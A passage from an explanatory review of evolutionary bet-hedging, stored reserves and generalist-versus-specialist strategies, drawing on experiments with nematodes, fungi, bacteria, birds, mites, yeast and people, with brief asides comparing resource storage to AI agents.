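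| Cysts | Hatched after first soaking | Hatched after both soakings |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 80% |
| Second year | 73% | 95% |
| Third year | 75% | 99% |

So the eggs that did not hatch at the first signal were still alive, and most of them hatched at the second. The researchers then tested whether hatching late reduced reproduction. They put 200 young worms on each of 125 carrot plants. About half the plants received worms that had hatched at the first signal, and the rest received worms that had hatched only at the second. The early worms produced an average of 61 new cysts per plant, and the late ones produced 50. The cysts did not differ significantly in size or in the number of young they contained.

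Fournet and colleagues conclude that the nematode clearly hedges its bets. Their experiment shows that hatching is spread over time and that late hatchers do slightly worse, but this is only half of the argument. They did not measure how often carrots fail, or compare the long-term growth of nematodes that spread their hatching with that of nematodes that do not.

A simpler explanation may account for much of the delay. The researchers suggest that some eggs in young cysts are in diapause, a programmed pause in development, and that the cold storage ended it. An egg that waits for winter to pass is responding to predictable seasons rather than hedging. Their second experiment supports this explanation, because after its new cysts had spent six months at 4°C, 98.6% of the young hatched within 32 days of a single treatment, leaving almost none for another year. But the cysts from the two older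 fields had already been through at least one winter, and about a quarter of their young still waited for the second soaking, which hedging could explain.

Fournet and colleagues suggest that waiting might also help an individual worm. A root has a limited number of places where worms can enter, and worms that fail to get in die, so a late hatcher may face less competition. They also suggest that spreading out hatching might reduce mating between relatives. They sampled only one field for each cyst age, and they acknowledge that the fields themselves could have caused the differences between old and young cysts.

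### A fungus with scheduled disasters

In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*, Graham, Smith and Simons (2014) worked with a mold whose spores can either germinate or stay dormant, like the seeds in Cohen's model. They let the dormant fraction evolve under five regimes that differed in how often an unpredictable "bad year" occurred, which field biologists cannot control.

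The experiment could distinguish between two accounts of what selection maximizes. If it maximized the arithmetic mean, dormancy should disappear wherever good years were common enough for germination to pay on average. If it maximized the geometric mean, the dormant fraction should rise in proportion to the frequency of bad years. (When a successful spore leaves very many offspring, Cohen's formula puts the best dormant fraction close to the probability of a bad year.)

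The results matched the second prediction. Across 88 separately evolving samples from 12 genetic lineages, the final dormant fraction was proportional to the frequency of bad years. Dormancy increased in lineages that began with too little and decreased in those that began with too much.

This experiment is probably the best evidence that selection can produce bet-hedging for the reason the theory gives. Because the researchers decided when bad years came, the spores had no weather signal to respond to, so plasticity is an unlikely explanation. A constraint on development might keep some spores dormant, but it would not make dormancy rise under one regime and fall under another. An ordinary individual advantage would not explain why dormancy persisted where germinating was better on average. The experiment also comes close to Simons's sixth standard, since it compares the amount of hedging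 with a prediction. However, the researchers supplied both the disasters and a fungus that already varied in dormancy, so the experiment does not show how often such conditions arise in nature.

### Bacteria that switch coats

In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) saw bet-hedging emerge in bacteria whose ancestors did not have it. They grew 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* for 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken broth. At the end of each round they spread cells on plates, where each cell grew into a colony. A line continued only if it had produced a colony that looked different from the type that began the round. The researchers started the next round with cells from one such colony and discarded the rest of the population.

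Most lines met this demand through new mutations. But in the ninth round, two of the 12 produced a genotype that could make two kinds of colony, one opaque and one translucent, without further mutation. Its cells switched at random between growing a capsule, a coat made of sugars, and going without one. Both lines kept this ability through the seven remaining rounds. None of the control lines, which the researchers always propagated from colonies of the ancestral type, evolved it.

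The researchers sequenced the genome of one switching genotype and found nine mutations. The last, in a gene called *carB*, caused the switching. Adding this mutation to the genotype's immediate ancestor made the ancestor switch, and reversing it in the switching genotype stopped the switching. The gene encodes part of an enzyme that helps make building blocks for DNA and proteins. The title of a later study, *Bistability in a Metabolic Network Underpins the De Novo Evolution*, suggests that the switching depends on a metabolic network that can settle into either of two states.

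An ordinary individual advantage partly explains why switching evolved. In still broth, the *carB* mutation made the bacteria fitter than their immediate ancestor, so the switching genotype became common enough for the researchers to notice. When they put the same mutation into the original ancestor, it caused switching but did not increase fitness. They also repeated the decisive round many times, and switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 from the original one. Its appearance therefore depended on earlier mutations that had nothing to do with hedging.

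Beaumont and colleagues argue that the genotype persisted because it hedged its bets. To test this, they repeated the selection without counting the colonies that the genotype made by switching. New genotypes replaced it every time, so fast growth alone does not explain its survival.

The experiment still departs from the theory in two ways. First, the researchers started each round with a single type, so the switching genotype never lost ground to faster-growing competitors, which they say would otherwise have eliminated it. Second, although the appearance of the next successful colony was unpredictable, the rule always selected against the type that was already common, whereas in Cohen's model a drought can follow another drought.

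Immune systems impose a similar rule, because they learn to attack the forms of a microbe they have already met. Many disease-causing bacteria have stretches of short, repeated DNA that the cell often miscopies. The errors turn surface features on and off at random, so a few cells may escape when the body recognizes the others. Even so, two years after the experiment, Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011) wrote in a review, *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, that little was known about the selective causes that led random switching to emerge.

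### Bacteria that survive antibiotics by not growing

Antibiotics revealed a familiar case of random switching in nature. When a drug kills a bacterial culture, a few cells, called persisters, usually survive, and the culture grows back after the drug is gone. A second dose kills almost all of their descendants and again leaves a few persisters, which shows that the first survivors were not genetically resistant. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, a fast-growing population of *Escherichia coli* contains about one persister per million cells, and a population descended from a single persister contains the same proportion.

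If one cell in a million is a persister, a culture of a billion cells contains about a thousand of them. If a drug kills all the other cells, the persisters need about twenty doublings to restore the culture. This protection barely slows the culture's growth, because so few cells stop growing.

Persistence could also be plasticity, if cells stopped growing because they detected the drug. *Population Dynamics of Bacterial Persistence* describes observations of single cells that count against this as a full explanation. Cells switched at random between the normal and persister states, and the persisters were there before treatment. The same study notes that responses to the drug also play a role in some situations. *From Genes to Ecosystems in Microbiology* therefore counts dormancy as bet-hedging only when it is at least partly spontaneous. It adds that a cell might not rely on detecting danger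 because the response may come too late.

It is harder to rule out that persisters are accidents. *Beyond Resistance* gives toxin–antitoxin modules as an example of random diversification. Each module is a pair of genes, one for a toxin that can halt the cell's own growth and one for an antitoxin that blocks the toxin. Chance fluctuations will occasionally stall a cell, whether or not selection favors this. Because stalling one cell in a million does so little harm, selection might never have removed it. However, geneticists have found mutants of *E. coli* that produce persisters far more often, so the rate is heritable and selection can change it. But to show that one in a million is the best rate, as Simons's sixth standard requires, a biologist would need to know how often the bacteria's ancestors faced lethal conditions and how long those conditions lasted.

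### What the organisms varied

In the plants, the fungus and the nematode, offspring become active at different times. A nematode that has hatched cannot return to its egg if the carrot dies. *Pseudomonas* produces different types of cells, and in *E. coli* some cells grow while others do not.

Bacteria can switch between growth and the persister state in both directions, but each cell switches at random, not according to which state will be better. A persister that resumes growth while the drug is still present will die.

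None of these five cases depends on an individual gathering more resources than it needs. *From Genes to Ecosystems in Microbiology* describes a closer example, the cyanobacterium *Anabaena*. Some of its cells turn into dormant forms called akinetes, which sink to the bottom of a lake and can start a new population after grazing animals or a flood have removed the other cells. Akinetes can also accumulate nutrients in the sediment. This benefit is a reason to doubt that they are a hedge, because the sinking cells may be part of a division of labor that would help the population even if the future were certain.

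## Stored reserves as insurance against shortage

A bird stores winter fat for its own use, so this kind of insurance is the closest match in biology to an agent that gathers resources in case it runs short.

### Why it can pay to overshoot

A bird that goes to roost slightly too thin may starve before morning, while one that is slightly too fat is only somewhat more likely to be caught by a hawk. If the bird knew exactly how much energy the night would take, it could store just that amount. When it cannot know this, it does better on average by storing more than it expects to need, because avoiding starvation on a few nights outweighs the small added risk of predation on the rest.

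Haaland and colleagues model this with a lopsided curve that relates a trait value z, such as the amount of fat, to fitness:

w(z) = 2 exp[−(z − θ)²/2ω²] Φ[α(z − θ)/ω]

The exponential part is a symmetrical bell of width ω centered on θ. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and reduces the left side of the bell. The larger α is, the more steeply fitness falls on that side. The researchers placed the curve's peak at z = 0 and let individuals vary at random around a mean trait value. They report that the mean with the highest average fitness shifted from the peak onto the gentler slope, by 0.044, 0.153, 0.297 and 0.458 for standard deviations of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

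The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Putting the paper's stated settings (ω = 1 and α = 5) into its formula gives shifts of about 0.23, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.39. These differ from the published values, which may come from a curve of a different shape. Under both sets of values, more variation calls for a larger safety margin.

Unlike bet-hedging, insurance raises arithmetic mean fitness. A bird that carries a sensible margin of fat loses nothing on average, and selection would favor the margin even if every generation met the same mixture of mild and bitter nights. Haaland and colleagues also found that the trait value with the highest geometric mean fitness lay further in the same direction, and they count this extra shift as conservative bet-hedging on top of insurance. In the most changeable environment they modeled, the extra shift was under 2%, because the genotype could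 reduce its shared risk more effectively by producing varied individuals.

The same trait can be insurance for one organism and bet-hedging for another. A large seed survives bad conditions better than a small one, but a plant that makes larger seeds makes fewer. Large seeds may be insurance for a plant whose seeds scatter over many patches, and bet-hedging for one whose seeds are all exposed to the same weather.

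The value of bet-hedging also depends on how often an animal takes a risk in its lifetime. In a simulation of foraging by Haaland and colleagues, a safe food patch always yielded 1.8, while a risky one yielded 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, an average of 2. Every animal at the risky patch got the same result at the same time. If each animal chooses once before it breeds, the risky genotype's geometric mean is √(0.2 × 3.8) = 0.87, far below the safe genotype's 1.8. If each animal chooses five times and adds up the food, the risky genotype's geometric mean is 8.9 and the safe one's is 9.0. With more choices, the risky genotype does better, because good and bad days even out within a lifetime. This holds only when gains and losses add up, since a bird that starves on the first night cannot make up the loss on the second.

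### A famine of unknown length

A small invented example shows what unpredictability does to the best reserve. Suppose a bird has to get through one famine, during which it finds no food and burns one unit of fat a day. The famine lasts N days with probability 0.5^(N+1). So there is a 50% chance that it lasts no time at all, a 25% chance that it lasts one day, a 12.5% chance that it lasts two, and so on. The average length is one day. Each unit of fat that the bird carries takes 0.05 off its chance of survival, because predators catch heavier birds more easily. A bird with R units outlasts any famine of up to R days, so its chance of survival is

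S(R) = 1 − 0.5^(R+1) − 0.05R

The table compares this bird with one whose famine always lasts one day and repeats the comparison with a cost of 0.3 per unit.

| Units of fat | Unpredictable famine, cost 0.05 | One-day famine, cost 0.05 | Unpredictable famine, cost 0.3 | One-day famine, cost 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.90 | 0.275 | 0.40 |
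| 3 | 0.788 | 0.85 | 0.038 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.769 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

When carrying reserves adds only a small risk of predation, the best reserve is 3 units if the famine is unpredictable and 1 unit if it always lasts a day. The average famine is equally long in both cases, so the difference is due to unpredictability alone. When the added risk is large, the best reserve is still 1 unit if the famine is predictable but 0 if it is unpredictable. A bird facing a predictable famine dies without a unit, so it must carry one. If the famine is unpredictable, the bird has an even chance of needing no reserve, and the risk of predation outweighs the benefit of preparing for the other half of the cases.

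An extra unit is worth carrying only if the probability that it saves the bird exceeds its cost. The third unit saves the bird only if the famine lasts exactly three days, because two units are enough for a shorter famine and three are too few for a longer one. The probability of this is 0.0625, which is more than the cost of 0.05. The fourth unit saves the bird with a probability of only 0.031, so it is not worth carrying. When a unit costs 0.3, even the first is not worth carrying, because it saves the bird with a probability of 0.25.

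So unpredictability can raise or lower the best reserve, which is finite as long as storage has a cost. In this example, each halving of the storage cost adds one unit to the best reserve, and cutting the cost fifty-fold, to 0.001, raises it only from 3 units to 8. The best reserve would grow faster as the cost fell if very long famines were more common. Adding units without end would be worthwhile only if storage had no cost, a case that matters more for money or data held by a trained agent than for fat.

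The calculation assumes that famines strike each bird independently. If one famine struck every bird at once, all those with three units would die in one famine out of sixteen, and their genotype would be lost. A genotype would then last longer if its members carried more fat than is best for each of them individually, or if some carried much more than others.

Real animals refill their stores, so they also have to decide how much to eat. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016), in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*, modeled an animal that finds food in each period with probability p. It burns one unit per period and can eat up to ten. It starves at zero reserves, has an even chance of starving at one unit and cannot starve at two. Each extra unit raises its chance of dying in some other way by one percentage point. They worked backward from the last of 100 periods to calculate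 how much the animal should eat at each level of reserves to have the best chance of surviving.

When food is certain, the animal should eat only when its reserves fall to 2 units. When the probability of finding food (p) is 0.8, it should start eating at 4 units, and when p is 0.4, at 7. Above those levels it should leave food alone and live off its stores. If extra weight is more dangerous, the target is lower and changes less with p, because a large buffer is too dangerous whatever the risk of shortage.

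When p is low, an animal's food is less regular, but it is also scarcer, and the gaps are longer. The model therefore shows that animals should store more when food is insecure, but unlike the famine example, it does not separate the effect of unpredictability from that of scarcity. Most of the experiments have the same problem.

### Fat and hidden food in birds

Comparisons between species fit the insurance account. Nettle and colleagues cite a 1987 study which found that bird species with unpredictable winter food carried more fat than those with dependable supplies. Later work by the same researcher found that species facing more danger from predators carried less fat.

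Experiments are more convincing because researchers can change the food supply and keep everything else the same. Ekman and Hake gave captive greenfinches either unlimited food or the same total quantity at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the eleven birds gained weight when feeding times were unpredictable, and the leanest responded most. Among wild willow tits, low-ranking birds carried the most fat, and they have the least secure access to food because dominant birds can push them aside. When researchers removed the dominant birds, the others lost weight.

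European starlings have been studied most. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) describes a 19-week experiment in which one group always had food, while another lost access to it for a randomly chosen five-hour period on five days a week. By the last week, the birds with interrupted food had gained about 2.7% in weight relative to the others, despite eating slightly less. Their plucked feathers grew back more slowly and the protective caps on their chromosomes shortened faster, so they may have stored fat by using less energy to maintain their bodies. In four shorter experiments, starlings gained about 3% within a week while eating about 13% less. *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* reports one of these, in which the birds worked harder for food when it became less reliable but still ate less overall.

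A gain of 3% is a small adjustment to a target weight, not unlimited accumulation. Zebra finches did not gain weight in comparable experiments. Starlings gained weight when an unpredictable schedule cut their daily feeding time by 29%, but lost weight when it cut that time by 40%. An animal can build up a store only if it can still get more energy than it uses.

It is unclear whether the birds were responding to unpredictability. In one experiment, starlings that lost their food for four hours at random times gained no more than starlings that lost it at the same four hours every day. In another, reliably signalling a five-hour gap made no difference. A third experiment found a larger gain under a random schedule, but that schedule also produced longer gaps. Bateson and Pepper point out that birds on a regular schedule may not have learned it, in which case it was unpredictable to them. They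 also suggest that selection may have produced a response to any irregular supply, because irregular food in the wild was usually unpredictable too. So the experiments show that birds store more when food is intermittent, which is a weaker claim than the one in the analogy with AI.

Some birds, such as chickadees, also store food outside their bodies, hiding thousands of seeds that they do not have to carry in flight. In 2002 Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska and Colorado under the same laboratory conditions. The Alaskan birds hid more food and were better at finding it again, as expected if stored food is insurance against harsher winters. But comparing two populations cannot show which feature of Alaska is responsible, since its winters are colder and darker as well as riskier. The birds also grew up in the wild, so early experience could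 explain part of the difference. Birds that hide food benefit from a good memory, and some biologists think fat and large brains are alternative ways of surviving food shortages.

### Bacteria that divide their stores unequally

Single cells also hold reserves. *Sinorhizobium meliloti*, a bacterium that lives in the roots of legumes such as alfalfa, can spend years in the soil between host plants. While food is plentiful, it stores energy in a fat-like substance called PHB. Ratcliff and Denison (2011) report in *Bacterial persistence and bet hedging in Sinorhizobium meliloti* that a starving cell then divides into two different daughters. One keeps most of the PHB and can survive a long starvation, while the other gets little but can resume growth quickly once food returns. Zhang and Rainey (2010), in *Bet hedging in the underworld*, also describe one daughter as suited to long starvation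 and the other to short starvation.

This combines a reserve with diversification. A cell that keeps the PHB has its own safety margin, like a fat bird, while the genotype has some cells prepared for a long famine and some for a short one. Ratcliff and Denison therefore call it bet-hedging. Their earlier conference paper, *Bet-hedging in starving free-living Sinorhizobium meliloti* (2008), argues that the best response to starvation depends on how long it will last, which the bacterium cannot predict.

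Unequal division could also be advantageous without any uncertainty. Suppose a cell has just enough PHB to keep one daughter alive for three days, and the famine will certainly last three days. Both daughters die if they share the PHB evenly, but one survives if it gets everything. The uneven split raises arithmetic mean fitness, so it isn't bet-hedging. Deciding between the explanations would require knowing how long starvation usually lasts in the soil and how much its length varies.

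PHB clearly helps starving bacteria, but other factors also matter. *Resource acquisition and allocation traits in symbiotic rhizobia* compared nine strains of root bacteria that differed in how much PHB they held. Three strains persisted notably well after 450 days of starvation, and two of those had started with the most PHB. But strains with similar stores fared quite differently.

In the photosynthetic bacterium *Synechocystis*, some cells also store much more PHB than their neighbors. *On the Role and Production of Polyhydroxybutyrate (PHB) in the Cyanobacterium Synechocystis* reports that when researchers separated high producers from low producers, each group gave rise to the same mixture again, so the difference is not genetic. The paper interprets it as bet-hedging, but random variation in the enzymes that make PHB would produce the same pattern even if selection had not favored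 it.

Storage by bacteria can also deprive another organism of resources. *Sinorhizobium* gets its carbon from the plant, which gets usable nitrogen in return. Carbon that the bacteria keep as PHB does not go toward supplying that nitrogen. Ratcliff's 2010 dissertation is therefore titled *Resource hoarding facilitates cheating in the legume-rhizobia symbiosis*. Unlike a bird's fat, which is a purely private store, this reserve is partly a transfer from a partner. This is closer to the resource gathering that worries people about AI, although the bacterium benefits through its own survival and reproduction and does not need to control the plant.

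### Food insecurity and human obesity

Nettle and colleagues propose that people, too, have evolved to store more fat when their food supply seems insecure. They call this the insurance hypothesis. It might explain why obesity in rich countries is more common among poor people, particularly women. If people had instead evolved to eat whatever they could get, the richest people should be the heaviest.

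A meta-analysis tested the hypothesis by combining 125 studies that measured both body weight and food insecurity, which researchers usually assess by asking people whether they have run out of food or worried about running out. Food-insecure people had about 21% higher odds of being overweight or obese. Adjusting for income and similar factors made little difference. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished because they found no association reduced the estimate by about a third.

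However, the overall figure averages over large differences between groups. Among women in high-income countries, food insecurity was associated with about 50% higher odds of high body weight. There was no reliable association among men and little among children, and the average across low- and middle-income countries was close to zero. More than half of the results came from the United States.

Nettle and colleagues offer explanations for these gaps. If extra weight was more dangerous for men in the past, because they ranged further and fought more, their model predicts that men's fat should respond less to food insecurity. But it also predicts that men should always be very lean, and men's average weight has risen as steeply as women's. The researchers conclude that something else must be making men heavier, and that it could be affecting women too.

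They suggest that people in poorer countries cannot build up the reserves they would otherwise want because the available food contains too little energy. In their model, food security explained 77% of the differences in reserves when an animal could eat a lot at a time, but 20% when it could eat only a little. A study in Trinidad and Tobago fits this idea, because food-insecure people there were no heavier than others but were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight. However, *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, a recent study in an upper-middle-income country, found that severe food insecurity raised the risk of obesity, with no significant difference between men and women.

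None of these studies shows that food insecurity causes weight gain in people, because nobody has randomly assigned people to it for long enough to find out. Bateson and Pepper describe the closest test, a series of experiments in which people ate either six meals a day or a number that varied from three to nine, with the same total energy over two weeks. Irregular meals reduced the energy people burned digesting food. Their weight did not change significantly, though it might have if the experiments had run longer. The participants also knew their schedules in advance, so their meals were variable but predictable.

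Animal evidence gives some support for a causal effect in mammals. Rats fed meals of unpredictable number and size for twelve weeks went on to gain more weight on unlimited food than rats that had eaten the same total in regular meals. Even if people respond the same way, the result need not be good for them today. A response that once prevented starvation may lead people to store too much fat where high-calorie food is cheap.

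### When uncertainty favors taking rewards at once

Keeping a reserve means giving up something now for later use. Unpredictability can also favor taking rewards immediately, because a smaller reward now is often better than a larger one that may never arrive.

Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed in 2013 that young children wait longer for a reward when the adult promising it has been reliable. An adult promised each child better art supplies, and either brought them or came back with an apology. Then the adult offered the child one marshmallow now, or two if the child could wait fifteen minutes. Children who had met the reliable adult waited about twelve minutes on average, and the others about three. The study had only 28 children, but the difference was large, and it suggests that a child who doesn't wait may have reasonably concluded that the adult is unreliable.

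As with the famine, however, unreliability and unpredictability are different. Suppose an animal can have one unit of food now or three units in two days. If the later food has a 50% chance of disappearing on each day, it survives both days a quarter of the time and is worth 0.75 units on average, so the animal should eat now. Suppose instead that half of all food sources never fail, the other half always fail on the first day, and the animal cannot tell them apart. The later food is then worth 1.5 units on average, so the animal should wait. The chance of losing the food on the first day is 50% in both cases, but in the second, food that survives the first day is certain to survive the next.

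*Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies* reached a related conclusion from three simulated tasks. Impulsive choices did well when the environment changed more than the decision-maker expected. According to this study, the same preference for quick rewards could be best in one environment and harmful in another, depending on how well the agent matches its environment.

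Researchers disagree about whether such a preference outlasts the conditions that produced it. One account holds that scarcity captures people's attention and makes them favor immediate rewards, and that the effect disappears when the scarcity does. *Individual differences in decision-making*, which draws on a long-running survey of older people in England, proposes instead that scarce or uncertain resources early in life cause a lasting shift toward consuming more of whatever is available. If resources later become abundant, this habit could make people more vulnerable to addiction.

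Taking rewards early does not always conflict with building reserves. A starling that eats heavily while food is available takes an immediate reward and stores it as fat. Bateson and Pepper cite a similar result in people, in which food-insecure adults with free access to vending machines for three days ate about 700 kilocalories a day more than others. Taking a reward now builds reserves only if the reward can be stored. When it will spoil or must be used at once, an uncertain future favors consuming it, which leaves nothing in reserve. The conflict is sharper for investments whose benefits come later, such as job training, because they require giving up a reward available now.

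Evidence that human impulsivity is an evolved response to early hardship is weak. Kometani and Ohtsubo (2022), in *Can impulsivity evolve in response to childhood environmental harshness?*, studied 692 people aged 40 to 45. If the response were adaptive, impulsive people should have done better than patient people among those from poor families, and worse among those from wealthy families. The study used three measures of impulsivity and five stand-ins for evolutionary success, including income and number of children, and none of the results supported the prediction. But childhood poverty measures harshness, and a family can be steadily poor, so the study leaves open whether an unpredictable childhood has a different effect.

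## When changing environments produce generalists

An animal that can eat many foods goes hungry less often than one that eats only seeds, so it needs less stored fat. Broad tolerance can therefore partly replace a reserve. Most people probably imagine this kind of tolerance when they hear that a changeable environment makes organisms flexible. But breadth usually involves trade-offs, and many changeable environments produce specialists.

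### Levins's trade-off curves

In the 1960s Richard Levins worked out when selection favors generalists over specialists. A graph of his argument might plot every possible type of organism as a point, with its success in heat on one axis and its success in cold on the other. The outer edge of the points is the trade-off curve, along which a type can do better in heat only by doing worse in cold. The heat specialist is at one end of the curve, the cold specialist is at the other, and the generalists are in between.

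The shape of the curve determines how good a generalist can be. Let x be the share of its capacity that an organism devotes to heat, from 0 to 1, and suppose that

success in heat = xᵃ and success in cold = (1 − x)ᵃ

If a is 1, the curve is a straight line, and a type with x = 0.5 has 50% of each specialist's success. If a is 0.5, the curve bulges outward and the same type has 71%. If a is 2, the curve sags inward and it has 25%.

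In work on trade-offs, the grain of an environment describes how it varies relative to an individual's lifetime, and it determines how results in heat and cold combine. In a fine-grained environment, each individual experiences both conditions, so its success is the average of its results in each. In a coarse-grained environment, each individual experiences only one condition, though its offspring may experience the other. If a whole generation experiences the same condition, long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of success across generations. The table gives the long-run success of three strategies when heat and cold are equally common.

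| Trade-off curve | Grain | One specialist | Generalist | Half of each specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulges outward (a = 0.5) | Fine | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Bulges outward (a = 0.5) | Coarse | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Sags inward (a = 2) | Fine | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sags inward (a = 2) | Coarse | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The generalist does best in both fine- and coarse-grained environments when the curve bulges outward, but loses to specialists when it sags inward. With an inward curve, a mixture of specialists does best in a coarse-grained environment, because either specialist alone dies out in the first year that doesn't suit it. In a fine-grained environment, the mixture only ties with a single specialist when both conditions are equally common, and does worse than the specialist for the more common condition otherwise. If heat takes up 70% of every lifetime, heat specialists score 0.7 and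 a half-and-half mixture scores 0.5. *The problem of mediocre generalists* summarizes Levins's result similarly: if breadth carries a fitness penalty and conditions change over time, selection can favor one specialist when the grain is fine and several when it is coarse.

A generalist can succeed without being equally good at everything. With the outward-bulging curve, if it is hot 70% of the time, the best type devotes about 84% of its capacity to heat and scores 0.76, compared with 0.7 for the heat specialist.

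The same reasoning applies to parasites that can infect two kinds of host. According to *The problem of mediocre generalists*, specialists evolve in models of infectious disease when a generalist is less than half as fit on each host as the specialist on that host, which means the trade-off curve bends inward. The more often a parasite passes between different kinds of host, the more selection favors generalists, even if generalism carries a disadvantage.

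These calculations don't depend on whether the changes are predictable. Hot and cold years that strictly alternate give the same long-run results as years set by a fair coin toss. In Levins's account, breadth is a response to variation, and unpredictability matters only because it rules out alternatives such as adjusting to a forecast.

### Gains that add and gains that multiply

A genotype can cope with varied conditions by producing only generalists or by producing a mixture of specialists. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2020), in *Generalists versus specialists in fluctuating environments*, found that which strategy does better depends on whether the effects of events within a lifetime add up, as food from successive days does, or multiply, as the chances of surviving successive dangers do.

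In their model, similar generalists and diversified specialists do equally well when effects add. When effects multiply, generalists always do better.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an animal lives for two days, each equally likely to be hot or cold, and all animals experience the same weather. Heat specialists score 0.9 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold one, cold specialists score the reverse, and generalists score 0.5 on either. The table gives the average result per animal for a genotype consisting only of generalists and for one with equal numbers of the two specialists.

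| Weather | Generalists, scores added | Mixture, scores added | Generalists, scores multiplied | Mixture, scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hot days | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| One hot day and one cold | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Two cold days | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

If the scores are amounts of food, the genotypes tie in every kind of weather. If the scores are chances of survival, one unsuitable day nearly always kills a specialist, however well it does on the other day. The mixture and the generalists then have the same arithmetic mean, 0.25, but the mixture's results vary more, so its geometric mean is lower.

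Haaland and colleagues also found that selection for geometric mean fitness can favor individuals that are more generalist than would be best for their own expected success (their arithmetic mean fitness). This extra breadth is conservative bet-hedging, and they note that earlier work had generally not found conservative bet-hedging to be better than diversified bet-hedging.

In the invented example, the generalists' advantage depends on the weather changing within a lifetime. If the weather were always the same on both days and changed only between generations, the mixture would score 0.41 every year and the generalists 0.25.

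### Bacteria and mites in alternating conditions

Experimenters can test whether generalists evolve by changing the conditions in which fast-breeding organisms grow. In *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues (2021) grew 24 populations of *E. coli* at temperatures that switched between 15°C and 43°C. The species does best at about 37°C. In eight populations the temperature switched each time the bacteria reached a low density. In another eight it switched at a higher density, so each spell lasted longer, and in the last eight it switched at random times.

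The researchers then took one strain from each population and compared its growth with its ancestor's. They called it a generalist if it grew significantly faster at both temperatures and a specialist if it grew faster at only one. Generalists were more common under the two regular regimes than under the random one, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Fast and slow switching did not differ significantly. The researchers also conclude that random switching favored specialists, but they found no significant difference in the number of specialists (p = 0.67).

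The regular regimes also differed from the random one in a way that has little to do with predictability. Populations in the regular regimes had to grow to a set density before the temperature changed, so they could not get through a cold spell without growing in the cold. Those in the random regime only had to last until the next switch. Having to grow at both temperatures may be why generalists evolved more often in the regular regimes.

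Two of the strains from the slow regular regime had come to depend on the alternation. They grew more slowly at 15°C than their ancestors when the researchers had kept them at 15°C beforehand, but at least as fast when the researchers had kept them at 43°C. So a regular cycle can also produce something like a specialist in that cycle.

Sometimes alternating conditions produce no adaptation. Laska, Magalhães and colleagues (2021), in *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist*, studied the wheat curl mite, a tiny crop pest that also lives on wild grasses. Biologists had long regarded it as a generalist because it occurs on about 100 species of grass. Genetic tests have since shown that the name covers at least 29 lineages that differ in the plants they can use, so part of the mite's apparent breadth came from grouping narrower lineages as one species.

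The researchers took one mite lineage that thrives on wheat and kept 10 populations on wheat and 33 on a wild grass called smooth brome. They moved another 30 populations between the two plants every three generations. Each population started with about 300 mites.

| Plants | Populations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat only | 10 | No extinctions in 39 generations |
| Smooth brome only | 33 | All extinct within 15 generations |
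| Wheat and brome in turn | 30 | All extinct within 22 generations |

None of the populations adapted to brome. In a separate test, the mites roughly replaced themselves on brome for three generations and then declined. A population that shrinks this fast may not last long enough for a useful mutation to appear and spread.

The design made things harder for the alternating populations because the researchers moved only about 300 mites to new plants every three generations, so a population could not build up large numbers on wheat to carry it through its time on brome. In the field such a surplus might matter, since the mites need somewhere to live between the wheat harvest and the next crop. Laska and colleagues found this lineage on brome only when wheat was unavailable, and they conclude that the grass serves as a stopover. The lineage survives a seasonal environment as a specialist by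 tolerating a poor host for a few generations.

### What breadth costs

Levins assumed a trade-off between performance in different environments without specifying its cause. Biologists often suppose the cause is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which the same gene variant helps in one environment and harms in another. But tests for such trade-offs have had mixed results. *The problem of mediocre generalists* reports that among viruses, higher success on one host can go with lower, higher or unchanged success on another.

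An experiment with yeast gives some idea of how often generalists have an advantage. Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, followed 448 lineages for 50 days, or about 500 generations, in 14 treatments. Seven treatments used salt and seven used copper. For each chemical, three treatments kept the dose constant at 0%, 40% or 80% of the amount that would kill the ancestral yeast, and four alternated daily between two doses, such as 0% and 80%. The yeast went through about ten generations a day, so no cell lived through a full cycle.

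The researchers measured how much each lineage had improved without the chemical and at the 80% dose. They plotted one improvement against the other and drew a line between the average for lineages that evolved at 0% and the average for those that evolved at 80%. A lineage from an alternating treatment that fell on this line had gained breadth with no extra loss of performance. One below the line had lost some performance in gaining breadth, and one above it had done better than the specialists' results suggested was possible.

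| Lineages from alternating treatments | Below the line | On the line | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 58 of 105 (55%) | 30 (29%) | 17 (16%) |
| Copper | 46 of 88 (52%) | 34 (39%) | 8 (9%) |

(The paper gives the first copper figure as 82%, but its own counts make it 52%.)

About half of the generalist lineages fell measurably below the line, and a minority rose above it. The copper results suggest that antagonistic pleiotropy was not the only cause of the shortfall. Lineages that evolved at a constant high dose of copper did no worse without copper than their ancestors, so there was no sign of a trade-off, yet many lineages from the alternating treatments still fell below the line. Fasanello and colleagues think that these lineages may have adapted more slowly because they had to adapt to two environments. Some might have caught up if the experiment had run longer than 500 generations.

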